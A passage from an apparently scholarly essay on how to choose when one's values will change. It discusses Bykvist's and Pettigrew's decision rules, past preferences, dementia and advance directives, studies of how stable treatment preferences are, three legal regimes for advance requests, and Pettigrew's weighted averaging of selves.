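| Outcome | Utility by the standards she will have if she writes it | Utility by the standards she will have if she doesn't |
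|---|---|---|
| She has written the novel | 3 | 8 |
| She has not written it | 5 | 4 |

Asking whether she will be glad doesn't help her, because she will regret either choice. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, discusses someone with the same problem about marriage, who will prefer to be single if they marry and married if they stay single. He proposes that only a person's feelings about a life while they are leading it should count.

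For Cheragh, this means comparing the 3 she would give to having written the novel, if she wrote it, with the 4 she would give to not having written it, if she didn't. The other two numbers don't matter, and since 4 is more than 3, she shouldn't write the book. If her higher standards led her to give the novel 6 and not having written it 9, she would feel stronger regret about writing it, but under Bykvist's rule she should write it, because 6 is more than 4. Pettigrew agrees that the regrets are irrelevant, but he would combine her later preferences with how much she wants to write the book now.

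Bykvist's 2006 rule relies on how good a life is for the person who leads it, which can conflict with what that person prefers. Suppose someone would be miserable if they stayed single and fairly happy if they married, but while married would prefer to be single. Their feelings about each life suggest that marriage would be good for them and single life bad. But according to the preferences they would have while married, the bad life is better for them than the good one. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that anyone who accepts both that desires determine what is good for a person and that preferences determine what is better for them risks incoherence. Someone who uses his rule therefore has to rely on how the person feels about each life, not on which life they would rank higher.

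The rule also needs a common scale for the two columns, which expected utility theory doesn't provide. Doubling the first column would reverse the advice to Cheragh. R. A. Briggs (2015), in *Transformative Experience and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that comparing a person's possible selves resembles comparing how well off two different people are. Briggs surveys possible ways to compare different people but points out that the two problems are not exactly alike, so a method that works between people may not work between one person's possible selves. Without a common scale, Cheragh can use Bykvist's proposal to identify which two numbers to compare, but not which is higher. The comparison is easier if she would be content in one life and miserable in the other.

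Even with a common scale, a rule based only on how later selves feel can favour lowering one's expectations. Pettigrew describes someone who can either campaign against oppression and make modest progress, or learn to value the society as it is. If learning to accept the oppression would leave them more satisfied, Bykvist's rule favours acceptance. Pettigrew raises this problem for theories that give equal weight to every self, but it is more serious for a rule that gives the campaigner's present values no weight.

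The table lists the rules with a case in which each gives an answer that is hard to accept.

| Rule | Hard case | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| Use present preferences only | Pettigrew's decision about adopting | A slight preference now outweighs any later preference, however strong |
| Plan naively | Ines | She ends up with the career she wanted least when she made her plan |
| Plan by predicting one's later choices | Ines, if she can't sign a contract | She gives up a plan that is better by both her present and her later values |
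| Keep to the plan | Ines, if she no longer believes in the clinic | She gives up her career for a project she thinks will do little good |
| Choose what one will be glad of | The fourteen-year-old; the two menus | The girl may have a baby now; the diner should take the pill that makes them hate both desserts |
| Compare how one will feel about each life while leading it | Deborah, if she would love the ill child slightly more; the campaigner | Deborah should conceive now; the campaigner should learn to accept oppression |

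## How much past preferences count

As a small boy, the philosopher R. M. Hare wanted to be an engine-driver. He imagines being offered the job years later, when he is about to start a PhD in Greek literature, and asks whether the old ambition should count for anything. Most people would say no. Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide what to do partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew uses the name Irrelevance of Past Values for the general claim that a person should give their past selves no weight in any decision.

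Many old wishes lose their force because they were conditional. The boy presumably wanted to drive trains because he expected to enjoy it, and the classical scholar would rather read Homer. Parfit's own example is harder to explain this way. When he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and not only on condition that he would go on wanting it. He later lost the desire, and he seems to doubt that the old desire gave him any reason to write poems.

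If past desires counted equally with present ones, people would have to keep track of how long they had wanted things, because a longer-held desire would count for more. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) describes someone, now permanently unconscious, who wanted for years to have their life extended whatever happened but changed their mind last year. Doctors who added up the desires might have to follow the wish the person gave up. This is a strong objection to treating past and present desires alike, though it leaves open whether past desires ever count.

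Another argument for ignoring past preferences is that nobody can fulfil them any more. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this argument in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*. People often want something to happen later, and if it does, their past preference is fulfilled, even if they have stopped wanting it. But that doesn't mean anyone should bring it about. In his example, Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to be strongly against selling, and now she is mildly in favour. If only the strength of a preference mattered, Tom should keep the house, frustrating his sister's current preference for the sake of one she no longer has.

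### Deathbeds and promises to the dead

Pettigrew's character Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values never count, he should call one, since he won't live long enough to change his mind again. Many people think Bill's lifelong values should count for something, which is why Parfit and James Griffin raised a case like this against Brandt.

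Brandt replied that we can ignore Bill's new wish because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that this leaves Bill with no basis for deciding, since his past values have no weight either. Pettigrew's own explanation is that Bill's values haven't changed, but terror tempts him to act against them, just as a box of chocolates can tempt someone who still cares more about their health. If so, Bill's current values are enough to explain why he should do without the priest.

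Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* while on holiday. On the way home she is in a car accident, and as she lies dying she asks for a priest. Few people would object, because she has really changed. The contrast is convincing, but someone at the bedside may not be able to tell the two cases apart, since a frightened man can also be a sincere convert. A nurse who isn't sure has good reason to call the priest, because a patient like Bill can still send him away.

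The wishes of people who have died are a better counterexample to Brandt. Roshni is eighteen and leaning slightly against going to university. Her grandmother, who has just died, gave up painting and country walks to teach her poetry, music and mathematics. Her grandmother never said that she wanted Roshni to go, but Roshni knows that she did. If Roshni let this tip the balance, few people would think she had reasoned badly. Pettigrew believes that we can benefit the dead by bringing about something they valued throughout their lives. A promise gives an even clearer reason. Someone who promised to look after a dying friend's garden should still do it after the friend has died, partly because the friend can no longer release them.

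### What a later self might owe an earlier one

Pettigrew thinks that people can owe something to their past selves even after abandoning those selves' wishes. For example, Blandine often stayed at home as a teenager to study and practise music while her friends were out. She has now lost interest in music, but her studying helped her win a place to read physics. Pettigrew argues that she should give her earlier wishes some weight when her friends ask her to join their band.

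His argument relies on what he calls the Beneficiary Principle. A person who has justly benefited from someone else's sacrifices has an obligation to give some weight to that person's preferences, and Pettigrew applies the same rule between the selves of one person. The strength of the obligation depends on several things:

- **Justice:** There is no obligation if the benefit is unjust. Pettigrew's example is a daughter whose parents pay for an expensive school that gives her unfair social advantages.
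- **Choice:** The obligation is stronger if the person sought the benefit, or kept it when they could have given it up.
- **Sacrifice:** The greater the sacrifice, the stronger the obligation and the more weight the person must give. A student owes more to a benefactor who remortgaged their house to pay the fees than to a billionaire who barely noticed the cost.

He is less sure whether the size of the benefit matters. If two strangers spend an afternoon looking for a lost child, the parents don't seem to owe more to the one who happens to find the child.

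The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued against similar principles by pointing out that nobody can throw books into people's houses and then demand payment for them. Pettigrew replies that someone can have an obligation even if nobody has the right to enforce it. To show that people can have a duty to consider preferences they don't share, he imagines a kidnapped group in which only one person at a time can make decisions. Whoever is deciding should consider the others, and a person's selves also take turns deciding. But nobody in that group has made a sacrifice, so if the comparison works, it gives every past self a claim, including the boy who wanted to drive trains. That is more than Pettigrew needs and more than most people would accept.

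People also do favours to create a debt. To exclude this kind of moral blackmail, Pettigrew counts an action as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any even if their intentions succeeded. Otherwise the action is an investment that may fail.

This definition is awkward for Blandine's case. If her younger selves practised so that she would become a musician, they were investing in something they wanted, and she owes them nothing under the principle. Pettigrew suggests supposing instead that they worked to put her in a strong position to choose, but then she honours their aim whichever option she chooses. They may also have hoped that she would choose music, as Roshni's grandmother hoped for university, but such a hope seems at most enough to break a near tie.

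Past values may also count differently depending on whether a person died with them or abandoned them. Pettigrew thinks this difference doesn't matter if a person is like a group made up of their selves at different times, because each self then ceases to exist with its values intact. Franklin-Hall gives a good reason to think it does matter. Values are partly judgements about what is worthwhile, so someone who changes them is revising an earlier judgement. An onlooker who simply weighs the old values against the new ones isn't treating them as judgements. Blandine can remember why music mattered to her and now thinks something else matters more, so on this view she has already dealt with her old wish by revising it.

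### Margo

Franklin-Hall's reasoning applies only to people who can still understand what they used to value. Dementia can take that ability away, and hospitals and courts then have to decide whether to follow the person's past or present preferences.

An *advance directive* is a set of instructions about a person's future medical care, in case they lose the ability to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the prevailing view is that carers should follow a directive if there is one. Without one, they should try to make the decision the patient would have made, which lawyers call *substituted judgement*. They should ask what is in the patient's *best interests* only if they know too little about the patient's former wishes. The preferences that count are therefore those from the last period in which the patient could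 decide. This works well for someone who is permanently unconscious, because they have no present wishes that could conflict with the old ones, but a person with dementia may have many.

The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as carefree and always cheerful. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to suppose that, years earlier, she signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains that Dworkin thinks ignoring the directive would be crueler than withholding the antibiotics, because it would compromise her autonomy and dignity.

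Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in having good experiences, and they end when the person stops enjoying the thing. Giving an old woman the dolls she loved as a child does not benefit her. *Critical interests* are interests in having the things one values come about, whether or not one experiences them. If a sailor cares about the preservation of his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead. Margo's wish to avoid what she saw as an undignified end is a critical interest. Dworkin thinks it is still hers, although she has forgotten it, because she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole that could replace it.

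Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, thinks that whoever decides for Margo should do what is best for her in her current condition. Dresser argues that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so it is too late to satisfy the interests Margo used to have. The example of the sailor's boat is a good reply, since people can act today on what someone valued in the past. It is harder to answer Dresser's claim that a patient's interests depend on their present capacities, so that dignity and privacy may no longer matter to someone who can't grasp them.

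Dresser's practical objections to advance directives would matter even if Dworkin were right about interests. *Advance Care Planning* lists barriers to informed choice, people's poor ability to predict what life with dementia will be like, and possible harm to those who have it. The evidence that people underestimate how much they will change fits the point about prediction. Dresser doesn't reject all directives, but argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) also appeals to the duty to protect people living with disabilities.

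It matters why Margo refused treatment. If she expected dementia to make her miserable, she was mistaken, and she might well have accepted the antibiotics if she had known how content she would be. Giving them would then respect her old values as well as her present ones. But she may have refused because she didn't want her life to end with dementia, however happy she was. In that case her old and new preferences really conflict, and no further fact about her condition will resolve the conflict. Many directives record only the refusal, so a sentence explaining the reason would help whoever has to apply them.

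Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that a person's capacities can determine whose wishes have authority, but thinks Dworkin asks for too much. *Respecting the Margins of Agency* asks whether we should follow a patient's earlier preferences or their present ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska's answer depends on separating the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to plan a visit to her family but still think that family matters, and carers can do the planning for her. Jaworska argues that while she can value things in this way, her present values should decide, even if she once valued independence above everything else.

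If Margo still values anything in this sense, she should get the antibiotics. Jaworska later argued that caring about something is enough, without any judgement that it is good, which would put many more patients above the threshold. She also argued that even when a patient falls below it, their interest in staying alive can outweigh a serious earlier wish, because a period of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. Jeff McMahan sides with the earlier person, partly because he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in continuing to live. Margo's cheerfulness is a reason to question whether that doubt applies to her.

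Any threshold produces odd results when a patient crosses it. Franklin-Hall imagines Ms. Bell, who used to care about keeping heirlooms in the family but now enjoys giving them to her neighbours. Suppose that at 85 she no longer cares about the heirlooms but still cares about other things, and that by 88 she doesn't care about anything. On Jaworska's view, her old wish counts for nothing at 85 and then matters again at 88.

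Franklin-Hall proposes looking at each value separately. If a person can still understand why something used to matter to them, their present view of it replaces the old one. If they can't, they never revised the old value, so it still counts as their last real judgement. Their present pleasures and concerns count too. Ms. Bell's joy in giving things away would matter alongside her old wish, and her daughter might try to satisfy both, perhaps by letting her give away things that aren't heirlooms. This seems better than letting one period of her life settle everything. It is less useful for Margo, who either takes the antibiotics or doesn't, and Franklin-Hall deliberately sets such life-and-death cases aside.

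*Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* instead treats dementia as a transformative experience and the preferences that result from it as legitimate. Comparing dementia to experiences like becoming a parent strengthens Dresser's point that people can't know beforehand what having dementia will be like for them. It is a less convincing reason to defer to the later preferences, because a new parent can usually remember their old life and say which they prefer, but a person with advanced dementia may no longer be able to compare the two.

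### How often people change their minds about treatment

Advance directives also rely on the assumption that people who refuse a treatment today would still refuse it when the decision arises. Researchers have tested this by asking the same people about their preferences more than once.

In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, 104 patients chose between care to prolong their lives and care to keep them comfortable, and 55 preferred to prolong life. A month later, 84 patients (81%) gave the same answer and 20 gave a different one. People answering at random would repeat their first answer about half the time, so the 81% shows that most patients had a real preference. Over up to three months of follow-up, 33 of the 104 (32%) changed their preference at least once, in no consistent direction. The true three-month rate was probably higher, because only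 44 patients stayed in the study that long.

Wishes about staying alive may be less stable than other wishes about care. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers began with 82 frail older people and asked them three times over 24 weeks how important various goals were. Among those with enough answers to compare, 86% gave stable ratings to being comfortable and 86% to remaining independent, but only 61% (33 of 54) to extending life.

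Some of these changes may be noise, as with answers to questionnaires about values. Rates of change also depend on how researchers count. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review of studies published after 2014, defines instability as at least one change during a study. More rounds of questions can only raise a rate defined this way, so a figure from a study with two interviews isn't comparable with one from a study with six.

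The evidence is thin for the people whose directives matter most here. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* reports that most of the research covers white older adults living at home in North America or Europe. The surveys also can't follow anyone past the point where they stop understanding the questions, so they can't measure what Margo would say. They do support the modest conclusion that a directive someone has confirmed several times over the years is much better evidence of a settled wish than one they signed once, and that people should review theirs while they still can.

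### Three legal answers

Legal systems have had to decide what happens when a person now seems to want something different from what they wanted earlier. England and Wales, the Netherlands and Quebec have chosen different rules, although the law in England and Wales concerns refusing treatment and the other two concern a doctor ending a patient's life.

| Law | What the earlier document can do | If the person now seems to disagree |
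|---|---|---|
| Mental Capacity Act 2005, England and Wales | Refuse a treatment, with the same force as a refusal by a competent patient today | The refusal is invalid if the person has done something clearly inconsistent with it |
| Dutch euthanasia law, after the Supreme Court's ruling of April 2020 | Allow euthanasia for someone with advanced dementia who is suffering unbearably | The doctor must consider whether the person's words or behaviour show that their situation isn't the one they had in mind |
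| Quebec's law on advance requests, in force since October 2024 | Allow medical aid in dying for someone who has the symptoms they described and appears to be suffering unbearably | A refusal stops the procedure |

The English rule is closest to Dworkin's view. To refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, a person must put the refusal in writing, sign it in front of a witness, and state that it applies even if their life is at risk. If Margo had done this, her doctors might have to withhold the antibiotics, however cheerful she was. But a refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that she failed to anticipate circumstances that would have changed her decision, and her contentment might be such a circumstance. The Act requires mental capacity for withdrawing a refusal, but it also makes a refusal invalid if the person later acts in a way clearly inconsistent with it,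 and that clause doesn't mention capacity. In 2021, the Court of Protection applied the clause to an elderly Jehovah's Witness with dementia, and found that her earlier refusal of blood transfusions was no longer valid. Without a valid refusal, doctors decide according to the patient's best interests, and must consider both past and present wishes.

The Dutch ruling came from the case of a 74-year-old woman who had asked in writing for euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home with dementia, but who had also written that she wanted to choose the moment herself. In 2016, a doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman tried to get up during the procedure, and her family held her while the doctor finished. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor of murder, and the Supreme Court let the acquittal stand. It held that a doctor may act on a written request from someone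 who can no longer express their will. What such a patient says or does, including any resistance, counts only as evidence about their condition, which the doctor interprets. They can no longer withdraw the request, because they lack the understanding to do so.

In Quebec, a person can make an advance request for medical assistance in dying only after being diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity. With professional help, they describe the symptoms that should mean it is time to act. When Quebec began accepting these requests, Canada's federal Criminal Code made no exception for them, and the province's prosecution service promised not to charge professionals who followed the provincial rules.

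Neither the Dutch nor the Quebec rules would allow a doctor to end Margo's life while she is content, because both require unbearable suffering. They differ when a suffering patient pushes the needle away. Quebec gives the present person a veto, which seems the safer rule because a doctor can reconsider after wrongly stopping but not after wrongly continuing. Staff still have to decide whether a patient who pulls their arm away is refusing to die or just doesn't want to be touched, since people with advanced dementia may also resist being washed or dressed.

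## Combining the preferences of past, present and future selves

Every rule that uses preferences from only one time leaves out a self who seems to matter, such as Pettigrew as he decides now or the parent he might become. Pettigrew proposes averaging the utilities of all a person's selves, which he calls the *Aggregate Utility Solution*.

He compares a person to an institution. The University of Bristol was the same university in 1925 and in 2018, although its members had changed. Similarly, a person lasts a lifetime but consists of selves who exist one after another. The present self is like a chief executive, who decides on behalf of the whole group and then hands over to a successor.

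### The calculation

To use the method, a person takes these steps:

1. List the possible lives that could follow from each option, including the utilities they would have at each time in each life.
2. Put all of those utilities on one scale.
3. Give each self in a life a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights within that life add up to 1.
4. Take each self's utility for the life it belongs to, multiply it by that self's weight, and add up the results.
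5. Multiply each life's average by its probability if they choose the option, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total.

As a formula, this is:

V(a) = Σ_s P(s, supposing a) × [Σ_t w_st × U_st(a and s)]

Here s runs over the possible lives and t over the times within a life. P is the person's present degree of belief, U_st is the utility function they have at time t in life s, and w_st is its weight. If the person's values never change, every U_st in a life is the same, the weights make no difference, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

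Aneri is choosing between police work and conservation work, and expects police training to make her value conformity more. Suppose she considers only her present self and one later self, with these illustrative utilities:

| Career | Present self | Later self in that career |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 2 | 7 |

If her later self has weight w and her present self has weight 1 − w, conservation work scores 6 for any w, because it wouldn't change her values. Police work scores 2 × (1 − w) + 7w, or 2 + 5w. She should join the police only if w is more than 0.8, which means giving her later self over four times the weight of her present one.

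The later self's 7 is only slightly more than 6, which fits Pettigrew's description of the case, but his illustrations use bigger gaps. In one, the later self gives police work 18 instead of 7, and giving that self a weight of just over a quarter is enough to favour police work.

Aneri also can't be sure that the training will change her. Suppose there is a probability p that it will, and that otherwise police work will always be worth 2 to her. Police work then scores 2 + 5pw, which is higher than conservation work's score only if pw is more than 0.8. If she is only 70% sure that she will change, she should choose conservation work even if her later self gets all the weight.

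The method gives a different answer about adoption. In the illustrative figures for Pettigrew's decision, adopting is worth 4.8 by his present values and 9 by a parent's, and staying child-free is worth 5. If he stays child-free, he keeps his present values, so that life is still worth 5 to him later. Adopting is therefore the better choice if the later self's weight is more than about 0.05. Unlike the future-only rule, the method also implies that Deborah should wait even if she would love the ill child slightly more, unless her later self's weight is more than six-sevenths.

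### What to average

Committees often vote, so it might seem simpler to combine the selves' rankings of the options. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three conditions that look modest. It must respect unanimous preferences, it must not let one member always decide, and its ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew doubts that the last condition is reasonable for a person's selves. His main objection to combining rankings is that a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. He makes the point with voters, but it applies equally to two people with three selves each:

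| | First self | Second self | Third self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, option A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Person 1, option B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Person 2, option A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Person 2, option B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

For both people, the first and third selves prefer A and the middle self prefers B. Any method that uses only rankings must produce the same recommendation for both people, even though the second person's middle self has far more at stake.

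Each self could instead work out its own expected utilities from its own beliefs, and these could then be averaged. Pettigrew objects that this can preserve an agreement that rests on conflicting reasons. In his example, Isaak and Jeremy both favour Silvio's over another restaurant, Thai Garden. Isaak is 90% sure that Thai Garden has only vegetables, in which case he slightly prefers Silvio's (2 against 1). If it has chicken, he much prefers Thai Garden (10 against 3). Jeremy is 90% sure that it has chicken, in which case he slightly prefers Silvio's (4 against 3). If it has only vegetables, he slightly prefers Thai Garden (2 against 1).

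Both therefore prefer Silvio's, Isaak by 2.1 to 1.9 and Jeremy by 3.7 to 2.9. But if they average their beliefs and their utilities separately, each menu gets a 50% chance, and Thai Garden scores 4 and Silvio's scores 2.5. Pettigrew accepts this result, even though it overrules a unanimous preference. Beliefs and utilities are a person's reasons for a preference, and he thinks a group should combine its members' reasons before drawing a conclusion.

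For a person's selves, he thinks only the utilities need averaging. The present self can use its own beliefs because all the selves are trying to find the same truth, but they share no such aim for their values.

Matthias Hild found that when beliefs and utilities are combined separately, the answer can depend on how finely people describe the outcomes. Pettigrew shows that his own method has this problem too. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. As he raises her, he will come to value whichever temperament he thinks she probably has and may strongly dislike the idea of the other. Each of his selves assigns an expected utility of 2 to being her parent and 1 to staying child-free. So if he describes the outcome just as "I become Sophie's parent", he should adopt her.

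If he instead lists "Sophie is an introvert" and "Sophie is an extrovert" as separate outcomes, the calculation includes lives in which a later self is wrong about her and assigns −10 to the daughter he actually has. With equal weights, adopting now scores 0, and he should stay child-free.

Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. Adding further detail then changes nothing, so the method gives a single answer. This is hard to do in practice, because the person has to include things that will matter only to a self who doesn't exist yet, and some of those may never occur to them.

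### Putting two selves on one scale

Suppose Aneri doubles all the utilities of the self that police training would form. The new numbers describe that self's preferences just as well, because utilities have no natural unit. But police work now scores 2 + 12w, where w is the weight she gives that self, and it is the better choice once w passes one third. If she gives her two selves equal weight, she should become a conservation officer on the original scale and a police officer on the new one. Her decision depends on the scale, so she needs a good reason for choosing one.

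We can use gambles to measure how strongly one self wants different things. We give Aneri's worst outcome 0 and her best 100, then ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good to her as police work for certain. If she says 30%, police work scores 30. This shows how strongly she wants police work compared with other things she wants now, but not how strong her desires are compared with those of a later self.

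Under the *zero-one rule*, everyone's worst outcome gets 0 and everyone's best gets 1. Pettigrew objects that someone could then change their utilities just by using their imagination. One of his characters, Michael, keeps thinking of more horrible tortures, and each new one becomes his worst outcome. This raises the utility of a lemon ice cream on his scale, though it is hard to believe that he now wants the ice cream more.

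The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy to compare people's preferences. Aneri might ask whether she would rather be her friend Ben with one outcome or her friend Camille with another, and use her answers to put both friends' preferences on one scale. To apply this method to himself, Pettigrew would have to judge whether it is worse to be his present self after losing his job or to be a parent whose child has lost theirs. He isn't sure he could. He also notes that, according to Paul, nobody can make such a judgment before a transformative experience.

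Jacob Ross, writing about uncertainty between moral theories, proposed looking for *fixed points*. If two selves agree on the value of each of two outcomes, and the outcomes differ in value, those shared values put both selves' utilities on a common scale. Police training is unlikely to change how much Aneri likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream, but these flavours don't give us fixed points. A full description of an outcome includes her career, and she will come to value every life as a police officer more than she does now. A less detailed outcome, such as "eating chocolate ice cream", doesn't help either, because its utility is an average over the lives in which she might eat it.

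The difference in value between her life with chocolate and the same life with vanilla may not change. This *fixed interval* gives both selves the same unit but doesn't fix the zero point. In many group decisions the zero point doesn't matter, because adding a constant to one member's utilities raises every option equally. But the police-formed self exists only if Aneri joins the police, so adding 5 to all of that self's utilities raises only the value of police work. Police work is then worth 12 to that self, and the weight needed falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

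Pettigrew's own proposal is *matching intervals*. A person compares how much their utility for one outcome has changed over time with the difference in utility between two outcomes at a single time. Suppose that before training, Aneri values police work at 2, conservation work at 6, and conservation work with a short commute at 7. After training, she might judge that police work has risen by the old gap between it and the short-commute job, which was 5. Police work is then worth 7 on her old scale. If she makes a similar judgement about how far conservation work has fallen, she has two fixed points, which are enough to determine the unit and zero of her new scale relative to the old one.

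This proposal avoids the faults of the others, but Aneri would be best placed to make these comparisons after she has changed, and she has to choose before then. She could ask serving officers how much their view of the job has changed compared with differences they remember from before training, but she would need to trust their memories and assume that she resembles them. She might still learn only that police work will be worth between 6 and 12 to her, so the weight her later self needs could be anything from 0.4 to 1.

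### Why a weighted average

There are other ways to combine utilities, such as taking the middle value. Pettigrew defends weighted averages with what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, which requires the combined utilities to be no further from the members' own than necessary. Three people might give these utilities to an evening out:

| | Omar | Pepijn | Quentin | First proposal | Second proposal |
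|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Darts | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The second proposal is closer than the first to all three people, so nobody has a reason to favour the first. If we plot each person's utilities as a point on a graph, the three points form a triangle, and the weighted averages are the points in or on it. Pettigrew uses a theorem from Bruno de Finetti, which shows that for any point outside the triangle, some other point is closer to all three people, which is never the case for a point in the triangle.

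The theorem relies on measuring distance in a straight line. Pettigrew derives this measure from five conditions, the last of which makes two people further apart if they rank options in opposite orders. Without that condition, we could measure distance by adding up the differences instead. A proposal that gives both activities 4 would then be 3 from Omar and 3 from Quentin. Since Omar and Quentin are 6 apart, no proposal could be closer to both of them, even though this one is outside the triangle. So the argument for averaging is only as strong as the case for the last condition.

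Even if the argument succeeds, it does not constrain the weights. It allows any point in the triangle, including the corners, where one self decides everything.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks there are few strict rules about weights, but, following Parfit, he suggests that people give more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to. A past self may be connected to the present one by having made sacrifices that benefited it. Two selves may also share memories, beliefs and experiences, which usually means that more distant selves count for less. Finally, they may share values, though Pettigrew counts only values that bear on the decision, so a future self doesn't lose weight for having different views on unrelated matters.

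Shared values matter when weighting selves because equal weights can favour learning to accept oppression over campaigning against it. Suppose Pettigrew's campaigner gives their society a utility of 2, in the past and now, and would give 4 to the slightly better society they could achieve by campaigning. If they instead learn to accept the oppression, their future self will give the unchanged society a much higher utility. With equal weights for the past, present and future selves, they should learn to accept it if that utility would be more than 8. If the accepting self's weight falls from a third to 0.1 because its values are so different, the utility has to be more than 22.

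Pettigrew also uses closeness to explain why Fernando should promise part of his pension to charity, even if his retired self will want the money very badly. Suppose Fernando now values promising at 6 and keeping the money at 4, while his retired self will value them at 2 and 10. If his present self has a weight of 0.85 and his retired self 0.15, promising scores 5.4 and keeping the money 4.9. If the retired self's 10 became 30 and the weights stayed the same, keeping the money would score 7.9, more than the 5.4 for promising. Pettigrew replies that a retired self with such extreme values is less close to his present self and should count for less.

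That only works if the weight falls fast enough. If it falls from 0.15 to 0.05, promising is again the better choice, but if it falls only to 0.1, keeping the money is still better. Pettigrew suggests how to measure the distance between two selves' values but gives no rule for turning that distance into a weight, so his claim that Fernando should always make the promise needs a further assumption.

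In *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) doubts that closeness gives the right answer even then. In the published book, the retired Fernando wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity when she retires. If closeness sets the weights, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better.

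Pettigrew can accept this, since he doesn't claim to have listed everything that might affect the weights. But Burri's main complaint is that the method can fit almost any verdict and so offers limited guidance. She still recommends the book, because she thinks "no work in decision theory can ultimately do much better." The complaint is fair, though the method rules some things out. On the original figures, for example, Aneri can join the police only if she gives her later self more than four times the weight of her present self.

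The answer also depends on how Aneri counts her selves. Suppose she gives her present self nine times the weight of any later one. If she counts one later self for each of forty years in the police, together they get 40/49 of the total weight, or about 0.82, and she should join. If she counts one for each decade, they get 4/13, or about 0.31, and she shouldn't. Pettigrew assumes that every possible life contains the same number of selves, and lists this among the simplifications that later work should remove. Weighting each self in proportion to how long it lasts would solve Aneri's problem, but not the problem of someone whose choice affects how long they live.

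Paul's views suggest a different objection. If people can't take up the perspective of the parent they might become, that parent's utilities are just figures about someone they don't know, and including them in the average treats the future self as a stranger. Pettigrew could reply that weighting selves by closeness already allows for this, because a self who is like a stranger gets little weight. But then the more an experience would transform someone, the less weight the resulting self gets, which biases the decision against transformation. It also seems wrong to treat a future self entirely like a stranger, since strangers don't have to live with the results of our choices about our own lives. The objection is stronger against relying on precise utilities for an unfamiliar self than against giving that self some weight.

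In a 2021 review of Pettigrew, David Strohmaier notes that the book gives only three pages to people's preferences about what to prefer, although Pettigrew returns to them when discussing weights. These preferences seem relevant here because Giang would like to care less about seriousness, which gives him a reason to give weight to a more frivolous later self. Aneri has no wish to value conformity more, and so doesn't have a similar reason.

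### When the weights change with the chooser

If closeness sets the weights, they change as the person does. Suppose Aneri has just started police training and gives most weight to her present self, who prefers a future with some autonomy at work. Years later, she still gives most weight to her present self, but that self now values conformity and prefers a future with less autonomy, so the same rule for setting weights gives the opposite result.

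The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that people are irrational if their preferences reverse merely because time passes, since others can exploit the reversal. His target is Parfit's claim that people may care less about their distant future selves because they are less connected to them. Connections fade quickly at first and then slowly. Most memories of the last few minutes are gone within an hour, but those that last a year will probably last another day. Suppose Alice values chocolate she will eat tomorrow at 0.4 of its value today, chocolate in a year at 0.1, and chocolate in a year and a day at 0.099. She would rather have one block today than two tomorrow, but she would rather have two in a year and a day than one in a year. When the year is up, she will want the one block immediately instead.

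Someone whose preferences change may pay twice for something they could have had for free. In Pettigrew's example, a friend offers him a spare ticket to either *Hamilton* or *In the Heights*. In the morning he prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little for that ticket rather than take the other for free. In the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights* and pays again to switch to the ticket he could have had for free.

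Economists have shown that someone can avoid this by discounting the future at a constant rate. Pettigrew points out that giving each self a fixed weight for life would also work, and he thinks the only principled fixed weights are equal ones. But then a person would have to give a self fifty years away, with whom they may share few memories or values, as much weight as their present self. He thinks many people would feel alienated from such decisions. Equal weights would also make it too easy to abandon one's values, as they do for the campaigner.

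Pettigrew therefore denies that being exploitable makes someone irrational. The theatre-goer loses money only if a friend offers those tickets on those terms, and no other set of preferences would serve him better in every situation. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day and had only one chance to choose, in the morning, he would have picked the show that his actual morning self liked less. Beliefs that break the rules of probability are different, because mathematical results show that someone who holds them could always have other beliefs that would lead to better bets on average, however the world turned out. These results require a fixed measure of how good a bet's outcomes are, which someone whose preferences change doesn't have.

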